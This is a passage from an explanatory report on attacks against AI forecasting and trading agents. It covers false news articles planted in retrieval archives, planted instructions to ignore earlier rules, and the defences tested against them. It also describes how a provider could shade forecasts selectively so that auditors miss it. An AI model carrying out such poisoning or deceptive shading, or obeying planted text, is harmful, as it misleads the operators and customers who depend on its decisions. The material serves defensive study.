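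In 29% of the attacked runs, the supervising model wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the rebuilt system let it replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident in its own forecast, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Its warnings about the article could not affect the result in any other way.

When Zhang and Stadie also tried two false articles that contradicted each other, the forecasts became bolder, though the researchers had expected more caution. The share of forecasts for moves too small to act on fell from 68% with no false articles to 31% with both. One forecast for the chipmaker Texas Instruments was a gain of 4.0% or a loss of 6.5%, depending on which article came first. An operator therefore can't count on conflicting evidence to produce a cautious forecast.

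The 90% retrieval rates are the least certain of these results, because each archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, far fewer than a web search covers. A large archive alone may not protect a forecaster, since Lu and Zhang's program retrieved 84% of the false articles from among millions. The amount of genuine coverage of the same topic seems to matter more. When a question asked whether a price would pass a certain level, the simple forecaster found the false article only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. A false article about a breakdown at a regional power station would probably compete with fewer genuine reports.

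The rebuilt systems also lack the originals' search tools. Alur and colleagues say the AIA Forecaster searches "high-quality news sources", and nobody has shown how often a fabricated article would get into those. Zhang and Stadie did not test the live systems, because that would have meant planting false financial news on the web.

### Why average accuracy can hide the attack

Suppose a provider forecasts each day whether the price of power will rise or fall, and is right on 10 days out of 20. A dishonest trader tosses a coin each morning and publishes a false story supporting the direction it gives. The coin also matches the actual price movement on 10 days.

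| | Correct before the attack | Correct during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days when the coin is right | 5 | 9 |
| 10 days when the coin is wrong | 5 | 1 |
| All 20 days | 10 | 10 |

The provider is as accurate as before, but its forecast now matches the coin on 18 days instead of 10. The trader knows each morning which way the provider's customers are likely to bet, and can trade before they do.

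Zhang and Stadie found almost this pattern in the stock forecasts. Accuracy was 48% without the false articles and 52% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But the articles raised accuracy from 46% to 86% on the 96 questions where the attacker's direction turned out to be right, and lowered it from 50% to 15% on the 87 where it was wrong. They had chosen the attacker's directions before they knew the outcomes, so the attacker was right about half the time and the two effects cancelled out. When they repeated the test on 37 stocks from ForecastBench, overall accuracy again barely moved, from 55% to 56%, but it rose by 29 points where the attacker was right and fell by 25 where the attacker was wrong.

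The cancellation depends on the forecaster having been no better than the attacker's guesses, which is a fair description of most attempts to predict a stock over a few days. If the provider in the example had been right on 16 days out of 20, following the coin would have cut that to 10, and its customers would have noticed. Lu and Zhang could double a Brier score with a similar attack because they aimed each article against the original forecast, on questions where that forecast was right more often than not.

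When all the false articles supported "no", the attack improved the Brier score of their most accurate news-reading forecaster from 0.184 to 0.177, because 85% of the questions resolved "no". An attacker who pushes forecasts towards the more likely outcome can therefore improve the provider's record.

Zhang and Stadie show that an operator who checks only average accuracy can miss an attack that controls most of the forecasts. They also conclude that monitoring a forecaster's output doesn't help and that detection has to examine the articles it retrieves, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They split the results by the attacker's success only for stocks, and they counted correct directions instead of using a Brier score. The average size of the error did grow, by 0.27 percentage points. They also didn't test whether an operator could catch the attack by comparing the provider's forecasts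 with those of a source that had never read the false article.

### Defences and what they cost

The two studies tested five defences in total, and Zhang and Stadie also combined two of theirs. Each percentage in the table is the share of opposed forecasts that ended up on the attacker's side. The first three rows come from Lu and Zhang, and the others come from Zhang and Stadie.

| Defence | Attack without the defence | Attack with the defence | After the attacker adapts | On days without an attack |
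|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of accepted publishers | 74% | 14% | 77% | Brier score almost unchanged |
| Separate forecast for each article | 56% | 18% | 52% | Brier score improves from 0.250 to 0.222 |
| Filter for machine-like text | 74% | All false articles removed | 67% | 5% of genuine articles lost |
| Model judges whether articles are fabricated | 74% | 23% | 32% | 27% of decisions change (18% in a plain re-run) |
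| Archive split into eight parts | 20% | 15% | 38% | 25% of decisions change (9% in a plain re-run) |
| Split archive and model as judge | 20% | 11% | 18% | 29% of decisions change (9% in a plain re-run) |

The last two rows start from a low figure because the systems did their own searching and often missed the article.

The publisher list kept only the 2,000 most common outlets in the collection. It worked until the false articles carried the names of listed outlets, because anyone can fake the publisher's name in a crawled collection. Signed feeds or verified web domains would make faking it harder. But Zhang and Stadie, who did not test a list, point out that one would probably admit press-release services, where anyone can pay to publish. In 2021, a fake release on one of these services announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about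 30% before Walmart denied the partnership.

Making separate forecasts limits how many of them one article can affect. Suppose eight runs each read different articles, and seven of them answer 0.12 while the one that has read a false story answers 0.90. The factory's agent would buy backup power if it used the average, about 0.22, but not if it used the median, 0.12. The median gives this protection as long as false articles reach fewer than half of the runs. Lu and Zhang defeated it with five false articles among about seven forecasts.

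Zhang and Stadie divided the whole archive into eight parts and let each run search only one. Confining a fabricated article to one run, instead of letting it appear in every run, cut reversals from 82% to 14%. Several versions of the same story overcame this defence when they landed in different parts. The split also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. That could hurt the factory, since the first true report of a failed power station might also be a single article.

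Lu and Zhang's text filter relied on machine-written text being easier for a language model to predict than human writing. When they generated less predictable articles, most passed the filter.

In Zhang and Stadie's tests, using a model to judge each article removed 99.7% of the invented ones, but also 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the fresh genuine articles. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been confident without the filter remained confident in the same direction. An attacker could evade the filter by altering one fact in a genuine article, and about two-thirds of the altered articles passed. These were much less effective at changing forecasts than invented stories, reversing 32% of opposed forecasts, not far above the rate expected by chance.

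The split archive and the judge worked better together. They withstood four articles of either kind, but sixteen copies of an altered article raised reversals to 18%. Zhang and Stadie count this as a defeat, under a rule they set before running the test. However, the test covered only 42 questions, and 9% of opposed forecasts reversed when they re-ran the undefended system without an attack, so the difference between 9% and 18% could be chance. The combined defense also took 48 model calls per forecast instead of one, and the judge discarded 39% of the genuine passages.

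Zhang and Stadie found that neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on ordinary days. The defences did disrupt decisions, which changed more often or disappeared because the forecast had become too small to act on. With too small a forecast, the factory might go without backup before a real spike.

Other possible defences remain untested. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to any event with only one source. This would use the doubts the supervising model already records, though it would slow the response to genuine scoops. A program that looked for confirmation would also need to recognise copies, since ten false articles from one author can look like ten independent sources. Bastani and colleagues report that Cassi, a company whose system ranks near the top of ForecastBench, has a model review any forecast that differs sharply from the market price. Neither attack study tested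 whether such a review would catch a false story.

The strongest defence in either study is splitting the archive, which a system that searches the open web can't do because it doesn't control the archive. The factory's operator can't use any of the defences, because the agent receives only the finished probability, not the articles. The provider would have to run and pay for the defences.

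## Providers with a stake in the decision

Every attack described so far came from outside the provider, but a provider may have its own reasons to send a false number. It may sell a product that its forecast leads people to buy, as the factory's provider would if it also sold backup power. It may want to avoid angry customers or look better informed than its rivals. It can change the number just before sending it, so it doesn't need a hairdryer or a fake news story. Economists call small distortions of this kind *shading*.

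### An adviser with different interests

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) presents the standard model of advice from someone who wants a different decision than the decision maker does. An adviser knows a fact that the decision maker doesn't and sends a message about it, with no penalty for lying. The decision maker knows how their interests differ, interprets the message with that in mind, and acts.

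In a simple numerical version, the fact is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker wants an action equal to that number, and the adviser wants the action to be 0.1 higher. If the decision maker believed exact reports, the adviser would report 0.1 more than the true number. The decision maker would expect this and subtract 0.1, the adviser would respond by adding more, and exact reports would stop being informative.

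The adviser can still credibly report "low" or "high" if both sides understand "low" to mean anything from 0 to 0.3 and "high" to mean anything above that. The decision maker then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who sees 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser truthfully answers "low". The boundary falls at 0.3 because an adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both actions.

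Some information gets through because exaggerating can move the decision further than the adviser wants. Crawford and Sobel show that the adviser in their model always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof of this theorem. When the two parties want nearly the same thing, the intervals can be narrow and the advice detailed. In the numerical version, a gap of 0.25 or more between what they want leaves a single interval, and the advice is worthless.

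The factory's case is worse because the seller profits from every purchase, so it would like to report a high probability every evening. A buyer who understood that would ignore the forecasts. A provider that also insured the factory against spikes would be more useful. If it preferred a purchase whenever the true probability was above 0.15, its advice to buy would still be worth following as long as the probability averaged at least 0.20 on the days it gave that advice.

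The model also assumes that the decision maker knows about the conflict of interest and adjusts for it. The factory's agent takes the number at face value, so a biased provider can harm it more than the model predicts.

### Paying for accuracy

Lying usually carries some penalty in practice, since a customer can compare forecasts with what happened. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) adds a second channel to the model, in which misreporting is penalized, and finds that the result approaches that of the original model as the penalty shrinks. A customer therefore needs to know how large the penalty must be to discourage lying.

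The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by being honest. Suppose the factory pays its provider a fixed fee minus a penalty of *W* dollars times each day's Brier score. Stating *q* when the true probability is *p* then costs the provider an extra *W*(*q* − *p*)² on average.

Suppose the provider also makes a $50 profit whenever the agent buys backup power. On a day when *p* is below 0.20, the provider can get the sale by stating 0.20, which is profitable whenever *W*(0.20 − *p*)² is less than $50.

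| Penalty rate *W* | Probabilities worth raising to 0.20 | Penalty for an honest 0.10 if a spike follows |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | all below 0.20 | $810 |
| $10,000 | above 0.13 | $8,100 |
| $500,000 | above 0.19 | $405,000 |

A penalty that nearly eliminates the lying would also ruin an honest forecaster the first time a spike followed a low forecast. No provider would sign such a contract for a service that saves the factory at most $80 a day.

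Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses this problem with the example of a mayor who asks a forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that, in general, a score that ignores such an interest can't prevent misreporting. His solution is to subtract from the forecaster's pay whatever she gains from the decision. The factory would deduct $50 from the provider's fee each time the agent bought. The provider would then gain nothing from the sale, so the ordinary score would reward honesty again.

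The solution requires the factory to know the provider's profit. If the factory knows only that the profit is between $30 and $70, Boutilier's bounds imply that the provider could gain up to $80 by lying under some deductions, and up to $40 if the factory sets all its deductions at the same point in the range. If the factory doesn't know that the provider sells backup power, perhaps through another company, it can't deduct anything.

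Boutilier also considers keeping the decision rule secret. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which false forecasts would benefit it, which weakens the temptation to lie but doesn't remove it. But a seller of backup power sees both its own forecasts and the factory's orders, so it would soon notice that the factory orders when the forecast is 0.20 but not when it is 0.19.

Providers are most tempted to lie near the threshold, where a tiny lie changes the decision. Boutilier notes that the two choices are almost equally good for the decision maker there, so each lie does little harm. These small harms still add up for an agent that decides every day for years. Boutilier recommends using forecasters whose interests match the decision maker's, or whose stake is small compared with the decision maker's.

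### When the decision hides the outcome

The factory learns each day whether the price spiked, regardless of what it bought. In many other decisions, what it learns depends on what it chooses. Suppose the factory has two old generators, will run only one, and asks a provider how likely each is to start. Generator A has a 60% chance and generator B a 5% chance. If the provider answers honestly, the factory picks A, and the provider's expected Brier score is 0.24. If the provider claims that A has no chance, the factory picks B and never tests the claim about A. The provider's expected score then improves to 0.0475, because B's failure is easy to predict.

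This provider has no outside interest. The general reason, given in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), is that a decision maker takes only one action and so sees the result of only one of the forecasts. The same problem arises in *decision markets*, where traders forecast the results of each possible decision before someone makes it. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all the actions alike can solve it if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best.

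One remedy is to choose at random some of the time. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a version in which every action has some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker divides the score by that chance. If the factory runs B only 1% of the time, the score for a forecast about B is multiplied by 100 when B runs. This offsets the low chance of B being chosen, so the provider can't improve its expected score by steering the choice. The drawback is that the factory must sometimes run a generator it expects to fail.

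*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids the random choices by using at least two forecasters whose scores sum to zero, so one gains only when another loses. The decision maker compares the actions by their most favourable forecasts and picks the best. If one forecaster understates the value of a good action, a rival can gain by forecasting it accurately. In every equilibrium of the model, the decision maker chooses the best action. But both methods assume that forecasters care only about their scores, so neither would stop a provider that earned $50 whenever the factory ran generator B from skewing its forecasts towards B.

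### LIBOR

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark interest rate based entirely on estimates from parties with a stake in it. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. Loans and financial contracts around the world used the resulting rate, and the panel banks held many of those contracts.

The dollar panel had 16 banks for much of the 2000s. The calculation discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the remaining eight. This *trimmed average* stopped a single absurd submission from moving the rate much, but a modest distortion could still move it slightly. Suppose a bank's honest estimate is 5.04%, which is among the middle eight. The highest of the four discarded low submissions is 5.00%. If the bank submits 4.90% instead, its figure is discarded and the 5.00% takes its place. The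 average falls by 0.04 / 8, or 0.005 percentage points. If the bank's traders hold three-month contracts on $10 billion that gain when the rate falls, they make $125,000 from that day's submission.

In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million. It admitted that its traders had asked the staff who submitted its interest-rate estimates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, it had also submitted low rates because high ones would have suggested that other banks thought it was risky.

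Outsiders had become suspicious years earlier from published figures alone. In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared the submissions with the price of insurance against each bank's default and found that several banks were claiming to borrow more cheaply than those prices implied. A bank that wants a lower average gains nothing by going below the fourth-lowest submission, so manipulated figures should cluster around that point. The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle later found this clustering in the submissions.

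Rosa Abrantes-Metz and her colleagues found that the banks' submissions had barely differed from one another for months before August 2007, and that the digits of the rate didn't follow the pattern common in natural data. But their comparison of LIBOR with other short-term borrowing rates didn't produce convincing evidence that anyone had shifted its overall level. Suspicious results from each of these screens can also have innocent explanations. Default insurance can be a poor guide to short-term borrowing costs, and banks in a calm market may face almost identical rates. The screens gave good reasons to investigate, but the evidence about motive came from the banks' internal messages.

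By 2026, courts had overturned or vacated all ten American criminal convictions and eight of the nine in England. In the case of two former Deutsche Bank traders, an American appeals court held that prosecutors hadn't proved the submissions false, because the bank might have been able to borrow at the rates it submitted. An honest estimate could fall anywhere within a range, and a bank could choose the most profitable figure in it. The same is true of spike probabilities. If forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether tomorrow's probability is 0.17 or 0.21, nobody can prove from the number alone that a provider that stated 0.21 was lying.

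The main American replacement for LIBOR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, uses interest rates on actual overnight loans instead of estimates for hypothetical ones. Providers can no longer choose a figure within a range, though trades can be manipulated too, as the Bitcoin contracts showed.

### Rain forecasts that err on the wet side

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 rain forecasts from the American broadcaster with actual rainfall at 42 places over 14 months. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. A user with the factory's costs who acted on those 20% forecasts would have spent $200 each time to avoid an average loss of $55.

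Nate Silver gives a commercial explanation of this "wet bias" in *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012). Viewers don't mind a sunny day when rain was forecast, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. A broadcaster that wants to keep its viewers therefore has a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain.

Bickel and Kim suspected that the software was at fault. The channel's meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of editing the probabilities directly, and a program adjusted the numbers to match. The program seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as much the same, because they all counted as dry. The two explanations are compatible, because a company has little reason to fix a fault that its viewers don't mind.

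A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), complicates the commercial explanation. It checked 12.8 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In the warmer half of the year, the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were on average 0.6 percentage points too high, down from 6.4 in the earlier study. In the colder half they were 3.2 points too high, up from 1.4. The two studies covered different places, but a steady commercial motive wouldn't obviously make the bias shrink in one season and grow in the other. Forecasts from the National Weather Service, a public agency with nothing to sell, were too low by 3.0 points in the warmer months and 1.7 in the colder ones, partly because its website often left out small probabilities, which the researchers counted as zero. A consistent bias is therefore a reason to ask about a provider's incentives,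 but it doesn't prove that they caused the bias.

One distortion was certainly deliberate. Bickel and colleagues report that the Weather Channel gave up some accuracy by avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain, because it believed people would read them as an admission of ignorance. Rain fell on about 22% of days, so a 50% forecast would have been a strong warning.

### Forecasting for the sake of reputation

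Economic forecasters face a similar temptation, because their income depends on how well informed they appear. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) compares two theories of how they respond.

In the first, clients judge a forecaster's talent by comparing her forecast with the outcome. Suppose electricity demand is usually 100 and her private data point to 120. Because she knows the data are imperfect, she gives them half the weight, so her honest forecast is 110. Clients who expect honesty will infer from 110 that her data pointed to 120. But she thinks demand will be about 110 and would look more talented if her data seemed to have pointed there, so she publishes 105. The theory predicts this kind of shading towards the usual value when clients expect honest forecasts. Once they understand what she is doing, she can no longer fool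 them, and her forecasts become vague instead of biased, much like the messages in Crawford and Sobel's model.

The second theory concerns contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. If twenty rivals all predict about 110, another forecast of 110 has little chance of being the closest. A forecast of 130 will usually be wrong, but the forecaster who makes it may win alone if demand is unusually high. Forecasts in such contests are therefore too far apart.

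*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested the first theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when those judging them expected the truth. They also behaved in ways that the standard theory didn't predict, so it is at best a partial account. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and ordinary bias in one model. This is sensible because one provider can have all three motives.

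These theories make it harder for someone running an agent to interpret agreement and disagreement between providers. Three providers that all forecast 0.10 may each be staying close to the usual value, and one that forecasts 0.40 may be trying to stand out. Providers could do either even if nobody profits from the factory's purchases.

### Selective shading and its yearly cost

Suppose now that the seller of backup power owns the factory's provider and adds 0.05 to every forecast. This changes the agent's decision only on days when the honest probability is at least 0.15 but below 0.20.

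If 12% of days fall in that range, with an average probability of 0.175, the year goes like this:

- Added purchases: 0.12 × 365 = about 44
- Average loss avoided by each purchase: 0.175 × $1,000 = $175
- Net cost of each purchase to the factory: $200 − $175 = $25
- Net cost over the year: 44 × $25 = about $1,100
- Added sales: 44 × $200 = about $8,800

The factory loses much less than it spends, because the backup power protects it on days when the risk is fairly high. The loss is also hard to notice, because about eight of the 44 added purchases will be followed by a real spike and will seem justified.

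If the honest forecasts were calibrated, adding 0.05 to each worsens the expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. For a provider whose forecasts stay near 0.10, luck typically moves a year's average score by about 0.013 in either direction, which is five times as much.

A constant addition also shows up in the yearly total. If spikes occur on one day in ten, the year's forecasts will add up to about 55 expected spikes, but only about 37 will occur. The seller can avoid this discrepancy by raising its forecasts only on the days that matter, perhaps through an unannounced model update. It could make the change even harder to detect by raising those forecasts to exactly 0.20. The table assumes that the honest probabilities for those days are spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.20.

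| | Adds 0.05 every day | Adds 0.05 on the 44 days | Raises the 44 days to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the factory | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Excess spikes forecast over the year | 18 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Rise in expected Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

All three versions earn the seller the same amount, so a careful one has every reason to choose the last.

The seller can also shade its forecasts differently for different customers. LIBOR was public, so everyone who used it saw the same number, but a provider that answers each customer over a private connection can send 0.20 to the factory and 0.17 to everyone else. Its published record will then consist of honest forecasts, and an outside auditor who checks it will find nothing wrong. To detect this, the factory itself would have to score the forecasts it received or compare them with another customer's.

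The seller also has more at stake than the factory. Preventing the shading is worth at most $1,100 a year to the factory, too little to justify hiring an analyst to look for it. At $50 profit per sale, the shading is worth about $2,200 a year to the seller, or about $110,000 if fifty factories with the same threshold use the same provider. With that much profit, the seller could easily afford an analyst to hide the shading.

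## How a distorted signal builds up in a long-running agent

The shaded forecasts in the previous section cost the factory about $1,100 a year because the agent made the same small mistake 44 times, but none of those mistakes affected any other day. An agent that runs for months can also carry a mistake forward, in its notes or in how it weighs its sources, so that an error on Monday changes the decision on Friday. There is good experimental evidence on how one false report changes one decision, but less on how errors grow afterwards.

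### One false report, one trade

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how false reports affect a trading agent, using about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. The agent was a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It received a stock's price, some technical indicators, its current holdings and the news, and answered buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. Wang and Saxena added one fabricated item to the news and counted the attempt as a success if the action or the quantity changed. The agent's decision never changed in 150 repeat runs with nothing added, so random variation explains few if any of the successes.

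False news changed the decision in 62% of runs, while planted instructions, such as orders to ignore earlier rules, changed it in 14%. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to misuse the agent's tools, but the agent had none, and excluding that kind raises the 14% to 16%. The agent had a fixed trading policy and mostly ignored text telling it to abandon that policy. But the policy also required it to act on news, and a false report that a chief executive has been arrested looks like news. Two such reports of about 30 words each changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

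The wording of a report could matter more than its claim. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the report of the arrest, the report's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Lu and Zhang found that the publisher's name made almost no difference to a forecast, but they swapped one publisher for another rather than removing the source, so both results could be right. Wang and Saxena's result is less certain, because it comes from five runs of each wording on a single stock.

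An attack's success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators, the closest thing in the study to a false forecast, changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena's explanation is that a fake panel can supply a reason to trade where the agent had none, but can't easily outweigh real indicators that already favour buying. They compared ten stocks with five others on a single day, so other differences between the stocks may have contributed. If the explanation is right, the factory is in the more vulnerable position, because its agent normally does nothing and has no other evidence to weigh against the provider's number.

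The attacks never changed the decision of an agent that already owned the stock, but this doesn't show that the agent was resistant. It would have sold anyway, so a false report that made it sell didn't count as a change.

The attacks also worked on more capable models. GPT-5, from 2025, changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labeled as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46% of trials when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Their successors might do better.

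To measure the financial effect, Wang and Saxena ran the original agent through two months of real prices for six stocks, starting with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of credit. A single false report changed the final value of the account by $30 or $125 on average, depending on whether it encouraged buying or selling. Ordinary market movements easily hide sums of that size. A campaign of false reports throughout the period had larger effects, though not always harmful ones. Reports that encouraged buying left the account $1,309 richer on average, mostly because of one stock, but they also deepened its worst fall by 7.9 percentage points. Reports that encouraged selling left it $309 poorer. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but their profit depended on how prices moved. The factory can't expect similar gains, because its extra purchases lose money on average.

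Published designs for trading agents offer little protection against any of this. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that both checks where a news item came from and compares it with other sources before trading. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs have public code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Commercial systems may have protections that academic papers leave out, but Wang and Saxena warn that builders copy a few of these designs.

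### How errors repeat, persist and grow

The simplest way for an error to build up is for the agent to keep making decisions near a threshold, which requires no memory. On each of the factory's 44 affected days, the extra purchase costs $25 on average. Any one purchase either gains $800, if a spike follows, or loses $200, so results vary by about $380 from one purchase to the next. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of purchases, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The expected loss therefore takes about 230 purchases, or more than five years, to match a typical swing of luck. The factory loses money from the first year, long before the loss would be clear from its accounts.

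Distortion can also build up through the agent's memory. If the agent reads an old note about frequent spikes alongside each new forecast, and both reflect the same false reports, it counts those reports twice.

Errors can also grow through feedback, when the agent's actions create the data it reads next. If the agent buys backup power every evening for a month, its log will contain 30 purchases and no losses. It may conclude that buying works and keep buying. But the log would look the same if no spike had occurred and the $6,000 had been wasted.

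In markets, feedback can pass through prices. Wang and Saxena's review includes a simulated market with a crash similar in size to the one that hit American stocks in May 2010. Adding 400 agents using a model that sells when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%, because each sale lowered the price that the other agents saw. One factory can't move the price of electricity this way, but hundreds that follow the same provider might. Their feedback could also reduce an error or create one in the opposite direction. If they all switch to backup power after a correct warning, demand on the grid falls and the spike may never come, making the warning look like a false alarm.

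Zhang and colleagues, who argue for system-level monitoring, list feedback loops among the causes of model drift. They treat the gradual distortion of a model's answers over many steps as a separate threat.

The fourth route is learned trust. Suppose the agent combines its provider's forecast with an independent one and gives more weight to whichever source has been more accurate. It weights them equally at first, but after the provider's forecasts have been accurate for six months, they get 90% of the weight. One evening, the true probability is 0.10, the independent forecast is 0.10, and the provider's forecast is 0.25.

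| Weight on the provider | Combined forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | Do not buy |
| 90% | 0.235 | Buy |

Giving more weight to accurate sources improves an agent's forecasts as long as the providers are honest. But a provider that plans to lie on a few valuable days can earn the agent's trust by being honest on all the others, so that a lie that would have failed in the first week later succeeds. If the agent calculates weights from a long record, a handful of lies will hardly reduce the provider's weight.

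### The size of a carried-over error

For memory and feedback, a simple model shows how large an error can become. Suppose an error of *b* enters the agent's estimate each day, and a fraction *r* of yesterday's total error remains. Then:

today's error = *r* × yesterday's error + *b*

If *r* is less than 1, the error stops growing when the amount that fades each day equals the amount that enters. Setting today's error equal to yesterday's gives a final error of *b*/(1 − *r*).

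Suppose the provider honestly forecasts 0.10 every evening, but the agent adds the extra risk recorded in its notes. False news adds 0.02 to that extra risk each day, and 90% of the previous day's extra risk carries over. The error levels off at 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.20, ten times the amount added each day.

| Day | Carried-over error | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.154 |
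| 6 | 0.094 | 0.194 |
| 7 | 0.104 | 0.204 |
| 14 | 0.154 | 0.254 |
| 30 | 0.192 | 0.292 |

On day 7 the agent starts buying, and buys every evening after that at an average loss of $100. An operator who looked for the cause in the news from that first evening would find only the same small distortion as on the previous six days.

For feedback, *r* measures how much of today's error returns tomorrow through the agent's own actions. If a false 0.01 in today's forecast leads to purchases that push tomorrow's forecast up by 0.005, *r* is 0.5, and a false 0.01 added every day eventually levels off at a total error of 0.02. If *r* reaches 1, the error keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

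This growth happens only if the agent adds each new error in full to what it remembers. Many systems instead keep a running average, for example with 90% of the weight on yesterday's estimate and 10% on today's evidence. A steady error of 0.02 in the evidence then adds only 0.002 a day, and the total error levels off at 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02, so the average delays the error but doesn't enlarge it. To know which case applies, an operator has to find out whether the agent treats its notes as a summary of past forecasts or as separate evidence.

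Errors also largely cancel when they point in different directions. If the daily error is equally likely to be +0.02 or −0.02, the carried-over error averages zero and is typically about 0.05 in size, a quarter of the 0.20 that a steady error produces. If the daily error strictly alternates between the two, the carried-over error ends up alternating between about +0.01 and −0.01, which is smaller than a single day's error. Honest mistakes often vary in direction, so they tend to build up less than manipulation, which usually pushes one way. If the false news stops, a carried-over error with *r* = 0.9 halves in about a week.

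Errors in the agent's estimates can average out to zero and still cost money. If the true probability is 0.18 one day and the agent believes 0.22, it buys and loses $20 on average. If the true probability is 0.22 the next day and the agent believes 0.18, it fails to buy and loses $20 on average. The average error over the two days is zero, but the factory is on average $40 worse off.

### Paired sessions with a financial adviser

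The model doesn't determine how large *r* is in real agents. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *AgentDrift*. They tested agents that recommend stocks by running each conversation twice with the same client messages, once with accurate market data and once with false data, and comparing the recommendations. An operator could routinely check a provider the same way.

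The researchers used real 23-step conversations with ten clients and seven models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At each step, the agent looked up market data and news, recommended some of ten stocks and updated its memory. The memory held the client's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, plus the latest recommendations. Each stock had a risk score from 1 to 5, and the agent was supposed to recommend nothing above 2 to clients with a low risk tolerance.

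Wu and colleagues reversed the scores in the corrupted sessions, changing Tesla's from 5 to 1. They altered the figures for past price swings to match, added three false headlines, and inserted a high-risk fund presented as safe.

Unsuitable stocks appeared in 65–93% of steps in the corrupted sessions, depending on the model, compared with 46–78% in the clean ones. But on a standard measure of ranking quality, the corrupted recommendations scored 99–125% as high as the clean ones. The measure compares the agent's list with an expert ranking that is the same for every client, and the experts rated risky stocks such as Amazon about as highly as safe ones such as Procter & Gamble. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for stocks that were too risky for the client, the scores fell by 26–49%. The factory's operator has the same problem with the Brier score, which doesn't take each customer's threshold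 into account.

Most of the harm appeared immediately. In 69 of the 70 client-model pairings, an unsuitable stock was recommended at the first corrupted step. Claude's first recommendations were unsuitable for one client in ten with accurate data and for all ten with false data. Over the full conversations the gap was much smaller, with unsuitable recommendations at 78% of steps with accurate data and 93% with false data. This was partly because the clients' messages often favoured riskier stocks than their stated tolerance allowed, which made the recommendations worse even when the data was accurate.

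The recommendations did not recover over the 23 steps, so the agents failed to correct themselves during the attack. Because the false data continued throughout, this does not show whether the damage would have lasted after the attack ended.

The effect also didn't generally grow. For five of the seven models, the paired recommendations differed less in the second half of the conversation than in the first. The average correlation between the differences at successive steps was 0.08. If the differences followed the carry-over model, that correlation would roughly equal *r*, and a steady error would grow by less than a tenth. This is only a rough guide, because Wu and colleagues measured how far two lists differed, which doesn't show the direction of an error. The correlation for individual pairings also ranged from −0.38 to 0.49, so errors may have carried over more in some conversations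 than in others.

To separate the effect of memory from that of direct reading, Wu and colleagues ran versions with Claude in which they corrupted only one of the two. The table also includes two milder attacks. The last column runs from 0, for recommendations identical to those in the clean session, to 1, for completely different ones.

| Condition | Steps with an unsuitable stock | Difference from the clean session |
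|---|---|---|
| Clean data and memory, run again | 78% (first clean run) | 0.17 |
| False headlines only | 79% | 0.18 |
| Corrupted memory only | 83% | 0.19 |
| Risk scores shifted by at most one point | 94% | 0.23 |
| False data only, clean memory | 95% | 0.31 |
| False data and corrupted memory | 93% | 0.38 |

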